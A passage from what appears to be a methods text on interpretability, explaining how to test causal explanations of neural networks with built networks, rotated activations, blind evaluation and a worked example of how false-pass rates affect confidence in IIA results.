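- compute every step and select the outcome at the end;
- check the first two drafts but accept the third automatically.

Built networks may be unrealistically easy to analyse if each variable has its own neuron. This can be fixed by rotating the activations and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate, which spreads each variable over many neurons without changing the network's behaviour. Someone who doesn't know which network is which should then run the full search and all the controls.

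Suppose the test accepts 18 of 20 networks that really use the verdict, and 6 of 20 that only store it. If half of all candidate explanations are true, a pass raises the probability of a true explanation to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

If only one candidate in five is true, the probability after a pass is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

These invented figures show why the rate of false passes matters as much as a high IIA. The rate could be higher for a large language model than for small built networks, because a search can combine many more directions in the large model's activations.
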